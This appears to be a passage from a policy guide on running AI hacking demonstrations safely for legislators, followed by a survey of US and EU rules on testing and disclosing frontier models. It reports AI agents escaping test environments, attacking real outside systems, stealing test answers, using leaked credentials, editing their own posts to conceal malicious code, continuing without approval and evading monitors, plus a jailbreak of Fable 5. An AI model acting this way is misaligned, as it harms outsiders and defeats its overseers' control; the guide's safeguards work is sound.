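OpenAI reports that in its own tests, by contrast, Astra broke security and safety rules less readily overall than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Both findings could be right, because a model can behave better across a wide range of work and still be worse in one respect. A presenter should give more weight to AISI's result, because it concerns attacks on outsiders, which a presenter most needs to prevent.

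If the rates for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from AISI's July test applied to a demonstration and every run were independent, the chance of at least one run with an out-of-scope action would rise quickly with the number of runs:

| Model | 1 run | 3 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 21% | 51% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3% | 8% | 25% |

A presenter who rehearses nine times and then performs once has made ten runs. The GPT-5.6 Sol figures rest on a single bad run, and the true rate for a particular demonstration could be far lower, especially if the network is closed, the target is easy and the instructions are clear. But a presenter using a model like Mythos 5 or Astra would be unwise to assume there will be no bad runs.

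An out-of-scope action can also ruin the evidence. OpenAI's agents were looking for the answers to a test meant to measure their skill at writing exploits. If legislators had seen only the final result, they might have mistaken a stolen answer for a successful exploit.

### Permission, the target and its data

The presenter should first get written permission from the target's owner. The document should list the systems, the dates, the methods the model may use, and whatever is off limits. If a clinic rents its server from a hosting company, the clinic can give permission for its login page but not for the server itself. Without a precise document, the two sides may have different ideas of what they agreed to, and discover this when someone checks the network records and finds an address that isn't on the list of permitted systems.

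The same limits belong in the model's instructions. Anthropic had set no limits on where its models could look for the hidden file they were supposed to retrieve, and it now thinks clear limits would probably have kept them off the internet. AISI hadn't thought it necessary to tell its agents to avoid deceiving people.

Instructions can help a lot. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments after the incident, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in OpenAI's ordinary products. A presenter can usually keep these in place, though a tester looking for a model's limits may have to remove them. Instructions can't replace a barrier, however. Opus 4.7, an older Claude model, acknowledged in its written reasoning that the company it was attacking was real, but continued the attack in all four runs.

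Next, the presenter should build a target for the demonstration, such as a copy of the clinic's system. If the model deletes the copy's database, the clinic can still see patients in the morning. Damage to the live system might go unnoticed until a receptionist can't open a record.

Every invented company, website and software package in the copy needs a name that no real one uses. Opus 4.7 targeted a real company because it shared a name with an invented one. A person can check the names in a few minutes, and internet authorities have reserved some domain endings, such as ".test", for this purpose.

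The presenter also has to confirm that the model can finish the task by the intended route. OpenAI and AISI both gave agents tasks that were impossible or appeared so, and AISI thinks such tasks push models towards rule-breaking. The presenter may see this in a rehearsal if the model stops making progress on the target and starts exploring everything around it. AISI now checks that its tasks are correctly specified and solvable.

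A purpose-built copy is less realistic than the original, and presenters should tell the audience how it differs. Carter Musheno argues in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that tests should not perfectly reproduce sensitive real systems anyway, given the recent containment failures.

The data and passwords in the copy must be invented as well. If the presenter fills it with real patient records, a successful run will show them on the screen and in the recording. A reused password is worse, because the model may try it elsewhere. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents used real credentials that people had accidentally exposed online. Before the session, staff can try each of the copy's passwords on the presenter's other systems and replace any that work. They can also put a distinctive phrase in every invented record, so they can detect a leak if the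 phrase appears outside the copy.

### Isolation that somebody has tested

The test environment had an open path to the internet that went unnoticed from April to July. Anthropic and Irregular each believed the environment was closed, and neither had checked every path. The models had also been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, which made things worse because they took real systems for part of the exercise.

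Someone who did not build the demonstration environment should test its isolation from outside. That person watches the connections leaving the building while a colleague inside the environment tries to reach a website, a public software registry and the presenter's office network. None of these attempts should succeed. They should repeat the test in the committee room, because a laptop that was isolated in the laboratory may join the guest wireless network when someone opens it.

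Complete isolation is difficult because the most advanced models normally run in the developer's data centre. The scaffold therefore needs a connection to the model, but the clinic's fake computers don't. The presenter can restrict that connection to a single destination and block everything else at two separate points, so that one mistake doesn't open the whole environment. OpenAI has adopted two independent layers of network isolation for its riskier tests. It is also restricting or replacing the internal services that those tests can still reach, since a model might get out through any of them.

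Unexpected traffic may be the first visible sign that isolation has failed. At AISI, agents had been acting out of scope for about three days before general security monitoring flagged data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI now has to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of allowing it by default.

### A person with the power to stop the run

On 27 June, OpenAI's alert reached people who could investigate it, and they let the evaluation continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they receive a serious alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. The company is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responds.

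Thirty minutes is too long to wait before stopping a demonstration that may last only an hour. One named person should be able to stop the run immediately, without asking anyone, and investigate afterwards. This shouldn't be the presenter, who wants to impress the legislators watching and so has a reason to let the model finish. If nobody has this authority, people will discuss anything odd that happens while the model keeps working.

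The person also needs a reliable way to stop the agent, because closing the window on the presenter's laptop may leave it running somewhere else. In rehearsal, the team should stop a run halfway through and check that no further commands or connections appear in the records. AISI ended all its runs and isolated the machines within an hour of its alert, which was quick for a large research system, but a presenter with one small network should be able to do this in seconds.

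### Logs and abort conditions

Full logs include every instruction and command, the model's written reasoning, every network connection, and anything a person typed during the run. Without them, the presenter can't tell whether the model reached a stranger's computer, or whom to warn if it did. The logs should go to a machine the model can't alter. AISI's agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless when someone publicly challenged the malicious code at the open source project.

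Warning signs in a log include a gap in the timestamps and a connection that no recorded command explains. Someone has to look for them, preferably on the same day. Anthropic had the transcripts of its incidents for months before a review found the problem.

Software can monitor the model's reasoning as it appears. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI was judging its own product in hindsight, and it also found that Astra-class models could evade such monitors when testers told them to. It is therefore necessary to check the network records as well.

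Abort conditions tell the person with the switch when to use it. The team should write them before the first rehearsal, in terms that leave little room for interpretation. For the clinic, the list could be:

- The model tries to connect to any address outside the copy.
- It tries to create an account or send a message to a person.
- It writes that the target may be real.
- The logs stop recording.
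- The agreed time runs out.

The third condition may cause some false alarms, since a model can wrongly suspect that a simulation is real. It is still worth having, because people without a list of conditions can talk themselves into continuing as easily as Mythos 5 did. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the malicious package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026, and went ahead.

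A model's request for permission is a safe stopping point only if the software pauses the model until someone answers. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes independent tests in which Astra requested approval and sometimes continued without receiving it.

### A recording as fallback

The last thing to prepare is a recording of an earlier run on the same copy, with the model version and the number of attempts stated at the start. If the live run hits an abort condition and the committee leaves in 20 minutes, a presenter without a recording has nothing to show and will be tempted to skip a check and restart the model before anyone understands what happened.

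For a model with a record like Astra's, a recording may be a better first choice than a live run. The committee could choose the task the day before, which would keep most of a live run's credibility. Staff would run the model overnight a fixed number of times, read the logs, and show the committee what happened, including the failures. The runs would take place inside a closed network, and staff would have time before the session to deal with any out-of-scope action they found.

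### What American law says about an agent that breaks in

Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against hacking, prosecutors have to show that someone accessed a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". Justice Department policy also requires them to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized, according to CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026).

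A run that stays inside the copy of the clinic's system is legally straightforward because the owner has agreed to it. A congressional committee that invites the demonstration can't give permission on behalf of a company whose computers the model might reach. If the model does reach them, the access is unauthorised, but it is harder to determine whether any person had the knowledge and intent that the crime requires.

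Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, would not consider a CFAA charge for the recent incidents under current law. Nobody at the companies had asked the agents to attack outsiders. But Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the Hugging Face attack, they would read like an indictment with a confession attached.

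Ohm's comparison conveys how serious the conduct was, but it assumes the element in dispute, because an employee who breaks into another company normally knows he has no permission. With an agent, prosecutors would have to show that the people who ran it knew it had no permission.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks they may be able to. He argues that the first company to have such an incident could say it didn't know its model would behave this way, but that no company could say so after several incidents. A defence lawyer could reply that knowing a model sometimes attacks outsiders is different from knowing that it is entering a particular computer without permission. The department's policy seems to support that reply, so prosecutors today would probably read the law more as Bailey does. Kajunju's argument would be much stronger against a presenter who watched the model leave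 its environment in rehearsal and then ran it again unchanged.

Some people would rather ask whether the developers were careless. Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the non-profit Abundance Institute, told a House hearing in December that people had designed the test environments, issued the credentials and supervised the runs. He said the law can require them to take reasonable care, and urged the Federal Trade Commission to use its existing powers over deceptive business practices. This approach avoids the problem of intent, but a regulator would still have to decide what reasonable care means for a technology that surprised its developers.

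Senator Josh Hawley has suggested amending the CFAA to make developers criminally liable for hacks by their agents. Bailey doubts that a change would help, because such laws are supposed to apply equally to every technology. Representative Eric Burlison wants to establish where existing laws fall short before Congress writes new ones. Other proposals would require incident reporting.

In August, without waiting for Congress, 15 state attorneys general asked OpenAI for more details about the Hugging Face attack, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, CyberScoop reported. A presenter whose model hurt somebody could face similar demands even without a CFAA prosecution. The permission letter, the isolation test and the logs would then be the best evidence that the team had taken care, but they would also show any warning it had ignored.

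## What must be reported to governments and the public

Under the main American and European rules on advanced AI, a developer may have to publish a safety plan, hand over test results, report an incident or give officials access to the model, depending on the rule. None of these rules requires a developer to demonstrate a model's hacking abilities to anyone. In the United States, much of what federal officials learned in 2026 came from voluntary arrangements.

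### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking abilities. They had the same deadline to design a voluntary framework through which developers can let the government examine a model early.

The Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) share responsibility for both. The NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials. The Commerce Department only has to be consulted, although its centre, CAISI, had become the government's main AI testing unit and shared information about models with the public, according to Gizmodo.

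Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and can help officials choose those partners. Under the order's wording, this period comes before even a limited programme such as Glasswing would begin, though press accounts often describe it as the month before a model's release.

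Officials with 30 days of access could learn far more than legislators do from a one-hour demonstration. But the order doesn't require developers to grant access, and it bars using the relevant section to create mandatory licensing or advance clearance. It also doesn't require the government to publish its results. Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

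An earlier draft had set the review period at 90 days. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reported that David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, welcomed the change because developers could now take part without delaying a release. He also said the framework was meant only for models with a "meaningful step-change" in hacking ability. The order doesn't contain that limit, and the actual threshold is classified.

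The order's firmest instructions are to agencies. CISA must help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Treasury must form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches, with the AI industry taking part voluntarily. The attorney general must prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but the order doesn't change what prosecutors have to prove under the CFAA.

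### A framework that nobody outside can read

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the AI framework on time, but would not say what it contained or when companies would start using it. The order classifies the benchmarks and the threshold but not the framework itself, so many observers had expected to read it. An official said the administration was not "going to broadcast" everything unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

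The next day, officials went through the framework with leading AI companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the companies agreed to it. A week later, however, *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (Campus Technology, 2026) noted that nobody had announced any agreements.

The public knows the framework's terms only from unnamed people. By their account, it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define either phrase. Companies should submit models that are nearly ready for launch. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, and the developer's employees have limited access to it. Models that anyone can download appear to be exempt, so the framework would not cover the Chinese models that most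 worry U.S. officials.

CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House had still not published the framework on 10 September. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the public could lose one of its best sources of information, the UK AI Security Institute, whose early tests of Mythos Preview supplied success rates, costs and limits that no congressional session had provided.

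Critics also doubt that the framework is optional in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it "voluntary" in name only. The order's text contradicts this, but a developer deciding whether to refuse a review would also consider what happened to Anthropic in June.

### The restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Late on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. The order applied to foreigners in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter containing the order.

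CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to make sure it complied, presumably because it could not tell which customers were foreign. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig therefore advised developers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

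Two weeks later, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers but didn't mention any change for Fable 5, Fortune (2026) reported on 27 June. For a few days, some defenders had Anthropic's strongest hacking model back while the public still could not use Fable 5, the more heavily safeguarded model, which returned on 30 June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Outsiders can learn almost nothing from that statement about what had been wrong or what had changed.

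A demonstration may have contributed to the order. The letter gave no details of the security concern, but Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. The company reviewed a demonstration in which this technique was used to find a few minor vulnerabilities that were already public. It said that other available models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

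Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the jailbreak sound trivial. Still, outsiders could test its defence by giving GPT-5.5 the same code and checking whether it finds the same flaws. If the model does, the demonstration proved that someone had got past a safeguard, but not that this gave attackers anything new.

None of these accounts links the order to the Mythos demonstration in the House on 13 May or to the NSA's tests on classified systems. The only evidence for a link is the timing, since Senator Warner described those tests the day before the letter arrived.

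Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It wants a process set by law that is transparent and "grounded in technical facts", and says this order did not follow such a process.

### Proposals in Congress

On 19 November, two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). According to CyberScoop, the bill would require AI companies to publish and follow safety frameworks, and to disclose how they use AI to do research and development autonomously. Companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties. AI companies would also have to set up channels for working with the government and outside researchers. A channel could mean anything from an email address to months of testing, so the value of this requirement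 depends on the bill's final wording.

Witnesses at the House Oversight Committee's hearing on 2 December disagreed about whether such a law is needed. Morgan Plummer, of the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, wanted Congress to make companies test their most powerful models for dangerous hacking abilities before release, report serious incidents, and give independent evaluators enough access to check that safeguards work. Neil Chilson wanted agencies to use the laws they already have, and Representative Eric Burlison wanted to find the gaps in those laws first.

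Burlison also asked how useful a rule can be if it takes two or three years to write and the technology has changed by then. This is a serious objection to a law that names particular tests, because the benchmarks that impressed people in April 2026 were too easy for the best models by September. The objection is much weaker if the law instead gives evaluators access, since they can choose new tests as the models improve.

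The existing laws that Burlison and Chilson mentioned mostly apply after someone has done something wrong. They would not routinely give officials a model's test results before its release, so Plummer has the better argument if Congress wants to judge a model before it can cause harm. If the main problem is careless testing, Chilson's approach could help sooner.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). They would have to publish information about these models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent organisations. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill was still waiting in September for a committee hearing, and that it would replace state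 safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

Anthropic has drafted a bill that would require testing, public reports on new models and regular reviews by registered outside evaluators, who would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent danger. The government could stop a model only if it could foresee a catastrophe in the near future, meaning more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or badly hurt. Even then, the department would have to ask a federal judge, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). An order like the one in June would therefore have needed a court's approval. That would protect Anthropic's business, but it would also force the government to show its evidence to a judge.

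Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that at the end of November, Dario Amodei proposed giving evaluators embedded in AI companies "employee-like access" and letting the government block models that independent tests find unsafe. So far, the leading companies have only promised, in September's White House accord, to have auditors assess their safety. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

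### Duties that already exist in California and Europe

California requires large developers to publish a plan for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. According to Brookings, the plan must cover independent assessments, protection of unreleased models, and incident response. For each new model, developers must also publish a report that summarises the results of its risk assessments. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is emerging around published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation.

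The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, including by attacking their safeguards, and to report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can order a developer to hand over documents and test results. If those are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a risk to the whole EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

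The developer must then provide access, which can include the source code. The Commission can also make a developer restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Developers must comply with the European power, but they do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model. The American framework lets officials see a model earlier, but only if the developer invites them. The AI Act's duties apply only if a company places its model on the European market. They would probably cover a model supplied to a German power company, but not one shown only to a committee in Washington. If the American framework does limit sharing with foreign governments, a developer could receive conflicting demands from Washington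 and Brussels.

No rule or proposal in the table requires a demonstration.

| Rule or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Test results | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | In force, voluntary for developers | The government produces its own, based on classified benchmarks | Voluntary, for up to 30 days |
| June order to Anthropic | Lifted | None required | None for officials; it cut off users |
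| California's law | In force | Public summary with each new model | None required |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August | To the Commission on request | Compulsory if the Commission asks |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline | Not specified in CyberScoop's summary | Channels for officials and researchers |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Public information about models | Review by independent organisations |
| Anthropic's draft | Private draft | Public reports on new models | Regular review by registered evaluators |
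| Plummer's proposal | Testimony | Tests before release | Compulsory for independent evaluators |

### Results with and without safeguards

A law that requires "test results" can leave readers badly informed if it does not specify which version of the model to test. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argued that developers should test each model before and after adding safeguards, and report both results. It found that companies rarely did so, and that many published results were too vague to guide policy.

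Two models with invented success rates on the same hacking tasks illustrate the argument:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | 60% | 5% |
| With safeguards | 3% | 3% |

A developer that published only the bottom row would make the models look equally safe, even though a thief who stole Model A, or a user who found a good jailbreak for it, would have a far more dangerous tool than anyone could get from Model B. Publishing only the top row would also mislead people, because ordinary customers can do equally little harm with either model.

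Both results would have been useful in June. The government apparently worried that someone had got past Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic answered that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed nothing special. To judge who was right, an outsider would need to know what the model could do with its safeguards on, with them off, and with this jailbreak.

The result with safeguards is harder to measure because it depends on how much effort testers put into getting past them. In its June statement, Anthropic said that testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Reporting the hours is helpful, but the statement gives no success rate. Anthropic also conceded that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, so any such result needs to be reported with its date.

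If a developer publishes a high score for a model tested without safeguards, attackers learn which model is most worth stealing or jailbreaking. Bowen and colleagues would require developers to report results with and without safeguards to approved government bodies, with a lower minimum for public disclosure. Developers already give American officials some of this information voluntarily. According to NIST (2026), which houses CAISI, developers frequently give the centre models with reduced or no safeguards, and their agreements allow testing in classified settings.

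Developers publish their own results mainly in model cards, also called system cards. The best entries are quite informative. Anthropic's Firefox results for Mythos Preview included the number of attempts and partial successes, and OpenAI made clear that its Astra results did not describe the default product. But developers choose the tests, and a card published at launch can't cover jailbreaks that people find later.

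### What the government has reason to classify

Secrecy is easiest to defend for the test tasks. If the NSA published its benchmark, developers could train models on the answers, deliberately or by accident, and later scores would mean little. Some tasks may also involve flaws that nobody has fixed. The arguments for and against keeping the threshold secret are more evenly balanced. A developer that knew the exact threshold could adjust a model to score just below it, and a foreign government could learn what the NSA considers dangerous. But a developer that doesn't know the threshold can't tell in advance whether its model will need a review.

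The case for hiding the framework is much weaker. It reportedly sets out who reviews a model, for how long, and under what security rules, none of which would help anyone carry out a cyberattack. Americans for Responsible Innovation called it "the rulebook" for keeping companies from endangering the public, and said it doesn't work if only the companies can read it. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee AI so that people can see and question its decisions. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who is usually wary of regulation, objected to what he called a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

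The government could keep the tasks secret and still publish how many there were, how often each model succeeded, and whether its safeguards were on. Even if officials rounded the figures or delayed them by a few months, legislators could compare them with a developer's demonstration.

### A public note after a closed session

After the House demonstration in May, the public had to rely on an aide's statement and the chairman's memory. The presenter could have prevented most of the confusion by agreeing on a one-page note with the committee beforehand and publishing it the same day. Such a note needs less detail than the claim sheet given to the audience, and it should contain nothing that would help an attacker.

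If something has to stay secret, the note should give the reason and a release date. For an unpatched flaw, that date can follow the disclosure deadline agreed with the maintainer. If the information is classified and has no release date, the note can name the agency that decided this and give the date when it will review the decision.

The note below describes an invented session about the clinic's login page.

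| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Who presented, and who paid | A university testing group, with its own funds; the developer provided free access to the model |
| Date and audience | 14 January 2027; nine members of a House committee and their staff |
| What the presenter claimed | The model can find and exploit a missing password check in a small clinic's records system |
| Target | A copy built for the session, with invented patients and no active defenders |
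| Result without safeguards | 4 successes in 10 runs |
| Result with the public product's safeguards | 0 successes in 10 runs, using ordinary requests and no jailbreak |
| Comparison | An older public model without safeguards: 1 success in 10 runs |
| Human help | None after each run began |
| Out-of-scope actions | None found in the logs of all 30 runs |
| What the audience saw | A recording of one success and one failure, and the results of every run |
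| What the presenter withheld, and why | The program's name and the form that gets past the login page, because many clinics have not installed the fix |
| When the presenter will release it | 15 March 2027; the group has published a hash of the full report |
| Who will answer questions and correct errors | The group's head of testing, at a public address |
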